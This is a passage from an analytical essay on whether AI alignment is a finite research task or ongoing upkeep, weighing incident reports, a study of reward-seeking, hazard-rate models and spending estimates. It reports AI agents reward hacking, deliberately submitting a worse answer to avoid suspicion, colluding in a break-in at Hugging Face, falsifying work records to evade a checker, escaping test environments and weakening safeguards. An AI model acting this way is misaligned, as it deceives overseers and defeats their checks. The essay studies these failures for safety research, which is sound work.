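A failure rate of "essentially zero" can also allow many failures. If a model passes 1,000 independent tests without a failure, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 0.3%, at 95% confidence. At that rate, an agent doing a million tasks a day would fail 3,000 times a day. Auditors try to provoke bad behaviour, so the rate in ordinary use is probably much lower, but the tests alone can't show how much lower.

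OpenAI found a similar improvement when it scored its own models on beneficial traits such as honesty and fairness. The scores rose substantially from o3 in April 2025 to GPT-5 Thinking in August and GPT-5.5 Thinking in April 2026. OpenAI also added a small amount of training on these traits to an otherwise standard mixture. The resulting model did better than a comparable one on over 80% of more than 50 tests, by over nine percentage points on average. This suggests that developers don't need to train against every failure separately, which would make a training recipe more likely to keep working on later models.

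### Failures that returned

A change in training can easily undo a model's good behaviour. In 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o with training that put more weight on users' approval, and the model became more flattering. Researchers had known for years that language models tend to flatter people, and GPT-4o had been in use for almost a year, but its good behaviour still didn't fully carry over to the new version.

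Reward hacking has persisted through several generations of models. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) collects recent examples from more than one company. METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release and detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. Anthropic reported that a Claude Mythos model accessed the correct answers without permission, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

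The break-in at Hugging Face was a much larger failure. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents on a cybersecurity test in July 2026 and meant to keep them isolated from one another. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged over 70,000 messages and files in about five days, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face.

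Many of the agents that first looked for ways to cheat had accidentally been given impossible tasks. They wanted a general way to get a passing score anyway, and they seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked, rather than to steal answers. To get results that would help the group, some ran experiments that put their own task at risk. An audit that examines one model at a time would miss this behaviour.

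The agents also believed that the scorer would read records of their work and disqualify cheats, so they looked for ways to falsify those records. About 7% of the transcripts that METR evaluated contained successful falsifications, all of them small. As far as METR knows, OpenAI had never set up the check that the agents were trying to evade.

OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* attributes the incident mainly to an internal research prototype that the company didn't intend to release. The incident is therefore weaker evidence about finished products, which may receive more alignment training. But the test also included GPT-5.6 Sol, and other developers have had similar problems. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, Anthropic has reported agents that escaped closed test environments to cheat on tasks, and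 METR has documented dozens more incidents across the major AI companies.

Only about half a year earlier, Leike had judged GPT-5.2 roughly as well aligned as Anthropic's best model. Yudkowsky (2026), in *The Talker Does Not Control The Doer (in Current AIs)*, offers one explanation for how a model can score well and still behave badly. He thinks the part that talks to people, and sincerely seems to want to obey them, doesn't control the part that does the work. He compares the talking part to Friedrich-Werner von der Schulenburg, the German ambassador to Moscow in 1941, who wanted good relations and passed on Berlin's reassurances, but learned of the invasion of the Soviet Union only hours before it began.

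If Yudkowsky is right, an audit that relies on conversation may not show how a model behaves in long tasks. He formed this view mainly from his own use of two models, so it needs better evidence. Researchers could test it by checking whether models that score better in conversational audits also cheat less in long tasks.

In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, Reuters reported. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model showed more deception and difficulty staying within authorised tasks. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. The tests caught GPT-6.1's problems before release, but OpenAI's earlier alignment work had not been enough to make that model acceptable.

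### Does training teach models to please the grader?

A model that cheats on one kind of test may have learned only a narrow trick. Reward-seeking, a more general habit, would be harder to remove. A reward-seeking model works out what earns a high score from its grader, the automatic process that scores its outputs, and does that even when users or developers want something else. As long as the grader rewards what the developer intended, a reward-seeking model behaves exactly like an aligned one.

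Højmark and colleagues, at Apollo Research and OpenAI, found a way to tell them apart by changing what a model believes about its grader:

1. The researchers described a fictional world in which the grader prefers one thing and another authority, such as OpenAI's leadership, prefers the opposite.
2. A language model turned this description into thousands of documents, including news articles, memos and academic papers.
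3. The researchers trained one copy of the model under test on these documents. They trained another copy on documents in which the two preferences were the other way round.
4. They gave both copies the same tasks and measured how much their behaviour differed.

The grader's preference could have been put in the prompt instead, but a capable model might disbelieve it or recognise that it is being tested. An authority whose preference conflicts with the grader's also matters, because a model that learns only that the grader likes a certain style of code might reasonably guess that users like it too, and adopt it to please them.

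The researchers first used harmless preferences, such as single or double quotation marks in computer code. They tested four versions of o3, saved at different points in a long run of reinforcement learning without safety training, and trained 36 copies of each. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the later versions sided more with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional EU law. The balance among those other three authorities changed comparatively little, so the models hadn't simply become more responsive to authority in general.

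Højmark and colleagues then made honesty the disputed preference. In one task, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but could finish the task only by breaking that promise.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards finishing the task | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
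| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

A second task, in which the model could falsify reports to a regulator, produced a similar pattern.

The honesty column shows why falling misalignment scores can mislead. The late version's honesty depended much more than the early version's on what it expected the grader to reward. A developer who tested only models that expected a reward for honesty would miss this, see broken promises fall from 24% to 9%, and might conclude that training had improved alignment. Anthropic's scores might have fallen because alignment did improve, but an audit can't fully rule out the same dependence on the grader if the model recognises that it is being audited.

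Training against reward-seeking could fail in a similar way. If a developer penalises a model for siding with the grader, the model may learn only that this particular grader gives that behaviour a low score.

The results have limitations. The o3 versions had no safety training, so they weren't the model the public used. The increase was smaller and less certain on two of the four main coding tests. Højmark and colleagues also checked the method on three models they had trained to please either the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. It mostly identified the right authority, but on three of four tests, the model trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader.

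The effect may also depend on the model. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried the method on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and didn't find the effect. Olmo 3 probably went through much less reinforcement learning than o3, which could explain the difference, but nobody has shown that it does.

Newer models also show signs of reward-seeking, so the problem doesn't seem to have ended with o3. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that a monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity detected awareness of a grader in around 5% of sampled training episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the model's written reasoning mentioned one. In Claude Fable 5, unwritten reasoning about graders increased over training.

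### Why a trait spreads

Evolutionary biologists use the Price equation to calculate how natural selection changes the average level of a trait. A simplified version for reinforcement learning is:

$$\Delta T \approx \eta\,\mathrm{Cov}(s,r)$$

Here *T* is the share of a model's outputs that have the trait, *s* is 1 for an output that has it and 0 for one that doesn't, *r* is the reward, and η is the size of each training step. If outputs with the trait get more reward than average, the covariance is positive and the trait becomes more common, even if it didn't cause the higher reward.

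*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes a test of the equation on small language models. The reward depended on a hidden quality of each answer, and the researchers gave some answers a trait that tended to accompany high or low quality. The trait spread when it accompanied high quality and declined when it accompanied low quality, closely matching the equation's predictions. A trait that no answer displayed couldn't spread, however highly it would have been rewarded.

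Small advantages can add up quickly. Suppose 1% of a model's outputs have a trait, and each round of training raises the odds of the trait by 10%. After 50 rounds, about 54% of the outputs have it, and after 100 rounds over 99% do.

This may help explain why Anthropic could remove blackmail so easily while reward hacking kept returning. Ordinary training rarely rewards blackmail, so once the right examples have taught a model to avoid it, little in training brings the behavior back. But cheating earns a reward whenever a grader has a flaw the model can find. Each time developers add training tasks, they probably add some flawed graders too.

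A wider range of tasks may also favour reward-seeking. According to *Physics of RL*, a toy model of reinforcement learning, a model can get better at a task by learning skills specific to it or by reasoning about what the grader wants. The specific skills may be of little use on other tasks, while reasoning about the grader could help on almost all of them. Suppose a model practises 100 kinds of task ten times each, and a general habit carries over 20% of the benefit of practice from each kind to every other. For each kind of task, the habit then gets the equivalent of 208 rounds of practice, while a skill that doesn't transfer gets ten.

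That conclusion depends on reward-seeking giving the model some advantage and transferring at least as well as other skills. *Physics of RL* calls several of its assumptions strong and unrealistic. A commenter points out that arithmetic also transfers well and has nothing to do with seeking reward, so varied training might strengthen many harmless skills instead.

In Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), Teun van der Weij and colleagues present a more general way to measure such effects. Their framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, describes the separate training pressures that make a trait more or less common, and they have tested it on several models and training set-ups. It predicts that more varied training, with the same computing power, favours strategies such as reward-seeking that work across many tasks.

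This is a reason to doubt that each generation will need less work, because developers keep adding new kinds of training. But van der Weij and colleagues hope to identify the pressures that produce bad traits so that developers can remove those pressures. If that worked, developers might prevent reward-seeking the way programmers prevent SQL injection.

### Has the hard part arrived?

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment stress-testing at Anthropic, thinks most language models of late 2025 were pretty well aligned. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, he writes that if he had to choose, he would probably pick the considered values of Claude 3 Opus over those of a typical person. He is still very worried about later models because he thinks developers have faced only the easy versions of the alignment problem.

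Oversight becomes hard when a model does things people can't understand well enough to judge. Hubinger thinks people could still read the transcripts of 2025 models and decide whether the behaviour was acceptable, even if they needed AI to get through the longest ones. The misaligned models he had seen were also easy to catch, because they often wrote down their bad intentions and researchers could bring out the misbehaviour with invented scenarios.

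He expects this to change as models become more capable. A weak model that plays a misaligned AI may imitate a science fiction villain and resort to crude blackmail. A stronger model can act on its best guess about how a real misaligned superintelligence would behave, so it would probably hide its aims much better.

Hubinger worries most about training on long real-world tasks, such as running a company. Making money over several years often requires resources and influence, so this training could reward seeking power. It could also produce an agent with long-term goals of its own. Such an agent would have a reason to behave well in training so that nobody changed those goals, and training could then no longer correct them. At the start of 2024, Hubinger put the chance that this would be catastrophic at 20–25%. It still concerned him most two years later, because developers had done little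 training of this kind.

He has also lowered his estimate of another risk, that pre-training alone would produce catastrophically misaligned AI. He used to put the chance at 5–10%, but now puts it at 1–5% because much larger models have shown no sign of it. This part of the problem may therefore turn out not to need solving.

The Hugging Face break-in fits Hubinger's account only partly. The agents often described their plans openly in their reasoning, and they were trying to pass a test rather than protect a long-term goal. But they also tried to falsify the records that investigators rely on. People could have understood most of the individual steps, but there were too many to read, so METR's investigators, who spent six days at OpenAI, had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that they considered often unreliable.

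Leike agrees that developers are still working "on easy mode". He expects that once people no longer understand what a model is doing, alignment work will feel like raising the score on a test that nobody can inspect or fully trust. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research told Transformer that basic methods for overseeing stronger models have worked better than he expected, though developers have put less effort into them than he had hoped.

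Adrià Garriga-Alonso is more optimistic about the same record because he thinks developers learn from the failures they survive. The removal of blackmail supports this view. Reward hacking fits it less well, since developers have known about it for several model generations and still haven't got rid of it. His argument also depends on developers noticing failures, which becomes less likely if models get better at hiding them.

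Even if he is right, the work may not end. Security engineers also survive most failures and learn from them, but their work continues. Being able to fail and try again makes alignment safer than it would be with a single critical attempt, but whether the work can end depends on whether the repairs last.

In *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026), Boaz Barak agrees that more capable models have also become better aligned, but he thinks alignment is improving too slowly to keep up with the stakes. Suppose each generation of models does something harmful half as often per task as the last, but people give it three times as many tasks. The number of harmful acts then rises by half each generation and is about 7.6 times as high after five. If the later tasks are also more important, the damage grows even faster.

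Barak wants methods that use more computing power to improve honesty, obedience and monitoring, and he expects that developing them will take many rounds of experiments. In March 2026, he was most encouraged that alignment had kept improving even though models had arguably become too capable for humans to supervise reliably. He credited this partly to the fact that there had been no very significant scheming or collusion, which allowed developers to use models to monitor other models.

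Four months later, hundreds of agents colluded in the attack on Hugging Face. Some of them worked hard to deceive a model that they believed was reading their records, behaviour that would make monitoring unreliable. Barak had warned that if models became schemers, developers would struggle even to measure their alignment. The attack doesn't show that AI monitoring has failed, though, because the agents didn't persuade a monitor to join them.

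### What would settle the question?

Most published scores describe a finished model, after its developer has done whatever work was needed to make it acceptable. A developer could learn more by testing how well the old work carries over:

1. Before training a new generation, the developer freezes the previous generation's alignment recipe, including its examples, reward rules and methods.
2. It applies this recipe unchanged to the new model and measures how often the model misbehaves.
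3. It then improves the recipe until the new model meets the same standard, and records how much research and computing power this took.
4. It repeats the process for each later generation.

If the frozen recipe removes 99% of known failures from each of the next four model generations, and the repairs take 20, ten, five and then two researcher-years, that would strongly support the solution view. If it removes 99%, then 90%, then 70%, and the repairs take about 20 researcher-years each time, the maintenance view would look much better. The recipe could also keep removing 99% of the old failures while new ones kept appearing, so researchers have to count the new failures separately.

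The tests would need to improve without the standard getting easier or harder. Outside researchers could write new scenarios for every generation and keep them secret until the recipe was frozen, so that nobody could train on them. They could also test some deliberately misaligned models to check that the audit still detects misalignment, and use Højmark and colleagues' method to find out whether a model still behaves well when it believes that its grader wants something else.

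A convincing test of whether alignment work carries over would have to compare model generations that differ in important ways. If two models have similar abilities and training, it is not surprising when the same alignment methods work on both. A harder test would compare models before and after a large increase in reinforcement learning, or before and after developers begin training them to run businesses for months at a time.

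To allow for Barak's objection, developers would also need to estimate how much harm the remaining failures could do. A failure rate of one in 10,000 might be good enough for a chatbot that suggests recipes, but not for agents that manage a power grid. If the acceptable rate falls every year, developers could make steady progress and still have more work to do.

Even several good results in a row would not settle Hubinger's main concern. If oversight becomes much harder once models are smarter than people, an alignment method could work for four generations of models and fail on the fifth. Experiments in which weaker supervisors oversee stronger models could give developers an early warning, while their own experts can still follow the models' work. If oversight gets steadily worse as the difference in ability grows, developers would have reason to expect trouble.

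## What does "research effort needed" measure?

On the solution view, "research effort needed" measures a stock, the total work that would complete the task of alignment, much as builders can estimate the total work a bridge will take. On the maintenance view, it measures a flow, the work required each year to keep a risk at a chosen level, much as a finished bridge needs inspections and paint every year.

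A common unit of research effort is the researcher-year, one person's research for one year. If alignment needs a fixed total of 10,000 researcher-years (a stock), 1,000 people could finish the work in ten years. If it needs 1,000 researcher-years every year (a flow), they would do the same amount of work in the first decade but then have to continue. OpenAI assumed a stock when it gave itself four years to solve superintelligence alignment, while NIST assumed a flow when it recommended constant updates to guardrails. A funder who wrongly expects a stock may close a programme just as the upkeep begins, while one who wrongly expects a flow may never fund the large project that would have made most of the upkeep unnecessary.

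### A total of unknown size

Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, drew a chart of how hard AI safety might be. It runs from "trivial" through the steam engine, the Apollo programme and P versus NP to "impossible". Engineers built useful steam engines largely by trial and error, long before physicists explained how heat becomes work. The Apollo programme employed about 400,000 people at its peak, but its engineers knew roughly what they had to build. P versus NP has been open since 1971, and nobody knows whether adding more mathematicians would settle it, or how many it would take.

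The chart spreads probability over all these levels. Anthropic similarly planned for optimistic, intermediate and pessimistic cases in its 2023 statement of its views on safety. In the pessimistic case nobody can make very advanced AI safe, and the company's job would be to collect evidence of this and warn people.

Hubinger uses Olah's chart to explain why he is still worried. He thinks alignment is no harder than the steam engine if developers only have to train away bad behaviour they can easily detect. But he thinks it could very well be as hard as Apollo, and that developers have seen little evidence against this. He is somewhat sceptical that it is as hard as P versus NP.

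Owen Cotton-Barratt, a mathematician then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, considered how to set priorities under this kind of uncertainty. His examples in *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty* include building an economical fusion reactor and proving or disproving Goldbach's conjecture. He contrasts them with giving every child a laptop, which would be hard, but people could estimate its cost fairly well.

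Suppose alignment needs somewhere between 1,000 and 1,000,000 researcher-years, and nobody knows more than that. It is tempting to call every total in this range equally likely. But that would mean being 90% sure that the answer is above 100,000, which is a strong opinion for somebody who claims to know nothing. It makes more sense to give each tenfold band the same chance, so that the total is as likely to lie between 1,000 and 10,000 as between 100,000 and 1,000,000. The chance that *E* researcher-years are enough is then

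$$P(E) = \tfrac{1}{3}\log_{10}\!\left(\frac{E}{1{,}000}\right)$$

The chance of success is 33% with 10,000 researcher-years, 43% with 20,000, and 53% with 40,000. Each doubling adds about 10 percentage points, so extra work matters much more when less has been done. Another 1,000 researcher-years would add about six points if people had done 2,000 so far, but less than a tenth of a point if they had done 200,000. *Project overview* (Cotton-Barratt, 2015) uses similar logarithmic returns to approximate the benefits of investment across many fields, including medical research.

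The ten-point figure depends on the range. If the total could be as high as a billion researcher-years, there would be six bands instead of three, and each doubling would add only five points. The example also assumes that some amount of work is enough. Suppose instead that there is a 25% chance alignment is impossible. If people then did 100,000 researcher-years without success, they should raise that chance to 50%, because the failure would have ruled out two of the three bands. A further doubling of effort would have a 15% chance of success instead of 30%.

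Researcher-years aren't fully interchangeable either. Ten thousand people can't do in a year everything that a thousand people can do in ten, because some experiments have to wait for the results of others. A stock of research therefore takes some minimum time to complete, however many people work on it.

Extra work can bring a solution sooner as well as make success more likely. In a follow-up, Cotton-Barratt points out that people should compare what would happen with and without the extra investment. If others would have solved the problem anyway, the extra work only brings the solution forward. For a fusion reactor, that might mean cheaper electricity five years sooner. Those five years could matter far more for alignment if they meant having a solution before somebody built a superintelligence rather than after.

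The usual method for comparing problems assumes a stock without mentioning it. *Beware point estimates of problem difficulty* sets out this method, which estimates the value of extra resources by multiplying three factors:

- Importance is the benefit of solving another percentage point of the problem.
- Tractability is how much of the problem people solve by increasing resources by one percent.
- Neglectedness is how large a percentage increase each extra unit of resources represents, so it falls as total spending rises.

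Two of the factors refer to the share of the problem that people have solved. That share has a clear meaning for a proof or a vaccine, but much less for work that never ends, such as computer security, where nobody can say what percentage is complete. On the maintenance view, a funder would do better to ask how much an extra million dollars reduces the risk this year and how long the reduction lasts.

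### A risk that returns every year

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguishes between step risks and state risks. People face a step risk once, when they go through a transition, and a state risk for as long as some condition lasts. Crossing a minefield is a step risk, because running twice as fast doesn't halve the danger. Living where a large asteroid might strike is a state risk, because staying twice as long roughly doubles the danger. Toby Ord makes the same distinction in *The Precipice* (2020), but calls step risks "transition risks" and counts the arrival of very powerful AI among them.

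The solution view fits a step risk well. If the danger lies in building the first superintelligence, people can prepare for that step, take it and be done. The maintenance view fits a state risk, which people describe with a hazard rate: the chance of catastrophe in a given year if none has happened before. If *h* is the hazard rate in year *t*, the chance of surviving *T* years is

$$S(T) = \prod_{t=1}^{T}(1-h_t) = (1-h_1)(1-h_2)\cdots(1-h_T)$$

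Small differences between hazard rates matter a great deal over long periods:

| Hazard rate | Survival after 100 years | Survival for ever |
|---|---|---|
| 1% every year | 37% | 0% |
| 0.01% every year | 99% | 0% |
| 1% at first, halving every decade | 82% | 82% |
| 1% in year one, a half of that in year two, a third in year three, and so on | 95% | 0%, but still 81% after a billion years |

A constant 1% annual hazard would seem safe in most years, but it leaves only a 37% chance of surviving a century. If the hazard starts at 1% and halves every decade, the chance of survival never falls below about 82%, because the later risks add up to little. Maintenance that only keeps the risk constant will therefore eventually fail, but it may never fail if it keeps improving.

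The hazards in the last row have an infinite sum, like the series that Hänni's argument about endless alignment depends on. Catastrophe is therefore certain eventually, but it is so far away that nobody needs to plan for it. A low constant hazard may also be good enough. Ord estimates the risk of existential catastrophe from all natural causes at about one in 10,000 per century, and few people worry about that.

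Keeping the hazard constant may take more work every year. If AI becomes more capable while the safety budget stays the same, the hazard could rise. If it started at 0.1% a year and doubled every decade, the chance of survival would be about 73% after 50 years and about 7% after 80.

The same risk can also be described as either kind. A developer might think of each new model as a separate step with a 0.1% chance of catastrophe. If developers around the world released 12 such models a year, the yearly hazard would be about 1.2%, which is higher than the constant hazard in the table. So people who disagree about whether alignment ends are partly disagreeing about how many dangerous steps there are. Yudkowsky concentrates on a single critical step. Someone who expects every generation of AI to bring new dangers expects a long series of dangerous steps, which is much like a state risk.

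### How much is it worth spending?

Security economists have a well-known answer for companies. In 2002 Lawrence Gordon and Martin Loeb of the University of Maryland published a model of how much a company should spend to protect a set of information. It uses the loss *L* from an attempted breach that succeeds, multiplied by the chance that somebody attempts one, and the chance *v* that an attempt succeeds with no extra protection. Spending *z* on protection lowers the second chance to *S*(*z*, *v*), with each extra dollar achieving less than the one before. The company chooses *z* to make this as large as possible:

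$$[v - S(z,v)]\,L - z$$

Gordon and Loeb proved that, for two broad families of curves, the company should never spend more than 1/*e*, or about 37%, of the loss it would expect without protection. The right amount is often much less.

For example, let *L* be $10 million and *v* be 50%, so the expected loss is $5 million. Suppose spending $1 million on protection would halve the chance of a breach, and spending $2 million would cut it to a third of its original value. The best choice under the model is then to spend about $1.24 million, which lowers the chance from 50% to 22%. The company does best to accept that remaining 22% chance, because further spending would cost more than it saved.

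Firms can repeat this calculation each year, so it suits the flow view, but several of its assumptions don't suit loss of control. It assumes that the company cares only about its average profit, can survive the loss, and ignores damage to everyone else. If a breach cost outsiders 99 times as much as it cost the company, and the company had to pay for all of it, the best spending in the example would rise from $1.24 million to about $21 million. An AI developer could therefore follow the model and still spend far too little from the public's point of view. Kjell Hausken also later found other plausible curves for which the 37% limit fails.

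The economist Charles Jones applies a similar trade-off to human extinction in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (2025). He starts from the value US government agencies place on one life when they write safety rules, about $10 million. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than average yearly output per person in the United States (about $85,000). He also points out that Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic, when the mortality risk was about 0.3%.

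His model needs a few more assumptions:

1. AI carries a single, one-time risk of extinction, which arrives after ten years. If nobody spends anything to reduce it, the risk is 1%.
2. Spending can remove at most half of that risk.
3. Spending a full year's GDP removes half of the part that spending can remove. A second year's GDP removes half of what is left.
4. People care about their own remaining lives and give no weight to future generations.

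If *g* is total spending, measured in years of GDP, the remaining risk is

$$0.5\% + 0.5\%\times\left(\tfrac12\right)^{g}$$

Jones calculates that the best choice is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for the ten years. That is 1.58 years' worth of GDP in total, and it would reduce the risk from 1% to about 0.67%. If the initial risk is 0.5%, the best share falls to 8.3%. When Jones varied his assumptions at random, with the initial risk anywhere from 0% to 2%, the best share averaged more than 8% and was at least 1% in most cases. It was zero in some cases, mainly when the risk was low and spending did little to reduce it.

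These are enormous sums for a third of a percentage point of safety. They follow from the high value the model assigns to a life and don't depend on any concern for people not yet born. In *Longtermism's Limited Role*, Shulman and Thornley similarly conclude that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already implies that governments should spend much more on preventing catastrophes in general.

The weakest part is the effect of spending, since nobody has measured how much risk a year's GDP would remove. In his *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI’s Existential Risk?”*, Danial Lashkari of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York praised the paper's boldness but noted "huge uncertainty" about its parameters. He thought a lack of data was no reason to abandon an important problem. The paper seems more useful as an argument that current spending is probably too low than as a source for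 the 15.8% figure.

Jones also assumes a step risk, in which the danger passes after ten years and spending stops, so the effort needed is a stock, a fixed total. If a new 1% risk arrived every decade, each generation would face nearly the same choice, since the later risks would reduce the value of its remaining life only slightly. Optimal spending in the model would then stay close to 15.8% of GDP for ever, unless earlier work made later risks smaller or cheaper to reduce.

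### A purchase with running costs

Most real projects need both a stock and a flow. A city builds a waterworks once and then pays to run it. In the same way, alignment might need a large effort to find good methods and a smaller one to apply, test and repair them for each new system. If *F* is the one-off effort, *k* the upkeep for each new system and *n* the number of new systems in a year, the total after *T* years is

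$$C(T) = F + \sum_{t=1}^{T} k_t\,n_t$$

Suppose *F* is 20,000 researcher-years. In the first year developers release 100 new systems that need careful attention, and each takes five researcher-years, so upkeep starts at 500 researcher-years. The number of new systems then grows by 20% a year. What happens next depends on whether the work per system gets easier:

| Upkeep per new system | Upkeep in year 20 | Total upkeep over 20 years | Total upkeep for ever |
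|---|---|---|---|
| Stays the same | about 16,000 | about 93,000 | No limit |
| Falls by 10% a year | about 2,200 | about 23,000 | No limit |
| Falls by 20% a year | about 230 | about 7,000 | 12,500 |

(All figures are in researcher-years.)

If the upkeep per system never falls, total upkeep overtakes the whole one-off effort in the thirteenth year. If it falls by 20% a year, the total effort for all time is 32,500 researcher-years, even though new systems keep appearing for ever, because the yearly flow of work shrinks fast enough to add up to a finite stock. If it falls by only 10% a year, the yearly flow keeps growing, because the number of systems grows faster than the work gets easier, even though developers would experience the fall as steady progress.

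How much effort alignment needs depends on whether the effort per system falls faster than the number of systems rises. Neither the size of the first breakthrough nor the existence of upkeep settles this. Testing an unchanged alignment recipe on each new generation of models would help developers measure how the effort per system changes. A good solution might raise *F* a lot and still be worthwhile, as safer programming languages were, because it lowers *k* for every later system.

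The formula counts all systems equally, though some would need far more upkeep than others. New attacks can also add work in a year with no new models.

### How much research is a researcher-year?

All these totals assume that a researcher-year is a fairly steady amount of work, which is no longer true. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives figures from OpenAI's November report. In October, agents working without human help completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%. OpenAI cautioned that researchers may have changed which tasks they gave to agents, so the figures don't measure ability alone.

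If agents succeed at 46% of a team's tasks, the team saves less than 46% of its labour, because it also has to check the results. Suppose the team has 100 tasks that would each take a person three hours, or 300 hours in all. Agents try every task, and the team spends half an hour checking each result, which takes 50 hours. The team then spends 162 hours doing the 54 tasks the agents failed. It has worked 212 hours instead of 300, a saving of 29%. If checking a result took as long as doing the task, as it might for a subtle argument about a model's aims, using agents would make the project slower.

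The rates also vary widely by task. EconoTimes reports 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that runs finished models for users. Agents can therefore greatly reduce the effort needed for some of the upkeep while barely affecting other work. OpenAI predicted in September that the tasks hardest to automate would take up a growing share of researchers' effort and hold back progress.

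In an OpenAI survey, the median researcher said they would give up 40% of their team's headcount to keep the best coding agents. That implies that six people with agents are worth about ten without them, so a researcher-year with agents in late 2026 equals about 1.7 researcher-years without them. In August the company's agents were already working 3.1 days for every human workday, which suggests that an agent's day is worth much less than a person's. Both numbers are crude, and the survey question was hypothetical.

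Computing power is becoming a large part of the cost of research. At list prices, the median OpenAI researcher's use of agents came to $2,400 a day in October, or about $600,000 over 250 working days. At the 90th percentile, it was $23,000 a day. OpenAI thinks computing power may hold back research more as other obstacles shrink. But Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that OpenAI still considers humans "central to AI development". An estimate of the effort alignment needs should therefore measure at least two things separately, people's time and computing power, since more of one doesn't always make up for a shortage of the other.

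More effort doesn't necessarily mean more progress, either. By OpenAI's count of workweeks, contributions to safety and alignment rose by 77% from January to September, the largest absolute increase in any research area it tracked. The company attributed the rise to new hires, staff who moved into safety work and the aftermath of the Hugging Face break-in. On the solution view, the rise is good news because people are working through the remaining problems faster. On the maintenance view, some of the extra work is repair. The figure alone isn't enough to tell which view is right.

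Agents can also add to the repairs needed. EconoTimes mentions an October incident report in which OpenAI described two internal coding agents that had weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behaviour. If AI speeds up the creation of new systems as much as it speeds up alignment research, it increases both the alignment work needed and the capacity to do it.

### A pause until when?

The choice between a stock and a flow matters most for proposals to stop AI development. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute wants a halt that lasts until people have solved alignment. If Großmann is right that nobody can solve it once and for all, that halt would be permanent.

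Even on the solution view, nobody could say how long the pause would last. Suppose the effort needed falls in the earlier range of 1,000 to 1,000,000 researcher-years, and people have already done 10,000 without success. If 1,000 researchers work through the pause, they have a 15% chance of finishing within ten years, 30% within 30 and 45% within 70. They would need 990 years to be certain of finishing. More researchers, or AI systems built before the pause, could shorten these times considerably.

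A long pause could still be worthwhile. Suppose building superintelligence now carries a 20% step risk, and preparation would reduce it to 10%. Suppose also that the world runs a 0.1% risk each year during the pause, perhaps because somebody might break the rules. A 20-year pause would raise the chance of survival from 80% to about 88%, and the yearly risk would cancel the benefit only after about 118 years. Waiting is better in this example because the pause makes a single step much safer. If the danger came back with every new system after the pause, halving it once would achieve much less.

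People who accept the maintenance view can still support a pause, but they need a different condition for ending it. They might allow development to resume when independent experts estimate that the yearly hazard is below a fixed level, developers have paid for the upkeep in advance, and a regulator can stop them again if the hazard rises. Development could then continue only as long as these conditions held, whereas the institute's rule pauses development until its condition is met. This approach relies heavily on estimates of the hazard, and nobody yet has a reliable way to make them.

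OpenAI ran a small pause of this kind in 2026. After the Hugging Face break-in, it stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It used the time to strengthen its research environments, attack them to find weaknesses and extend its monitoring. It then restarted parts of the work under tighter controls, without waiting for a solution to alignment.

The episode also shows that when a company restricts some models, the computing power can move to others. On 7 August the company restricted its Astra models further because of early evidence that they might have critical hacking abilities. Over the next week, the computing power going to reinforcement learning on those models fell by 59%, but researchers moved much of it to other models, offsetting about 85% of the fall. Anyone who designs a pause has to decide how the freed computing power may be used.

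### From certificates to monitors

If alignment were a stock, an inspector could in principle certify a finished method once, and developers could keep using it. If it is a flow, certificates go out of date and somebody has to monitor the systems in use. Drug regulators do both, approving a drug after trials and then collecting reports of side effects too rare to have appeared in them.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) defines the monitorability of an AI system as how well people can tell what it is doing and whether it is working as they intended. A good monitor can detect mistakes and unauthorised actions or strategies, then trigger an automatic safeguard or alert a person. The institute warns that some of the most useful monitoring techniques could get worse as AI develops. A company that uses a monitor therefore needs to keep maintaining it.

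Some of this decline has already begun. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026), Jack Lindsey of Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. A monitor that reads a model's reasoning can't catch a plan the model never writes down. OpenAI has also found that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

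This is one reason Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside neural networks, has changed direction. For years it mainly aimed to understand a network's mechanisms fully by breaking it into parts and describing how they work together. That would require a stock of effort, at least for a single network. On 3 December 2026 Lindsey announced that the team now focuses on research that should help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. He added that the company increasingly has to investigate unwanted behaviour, such as cyberattacks on real systems and attempts to hide forbidden actions, and that investigators need to know what a model was "thinking" when it acted.

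The new tools give up completeness for usefulness. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe one that translates a model's internal activity into ordinary text:

1. The researchers record the model's activity at some point as a long list of numbers.
2. One copy of the model turns the numbers into a written description.
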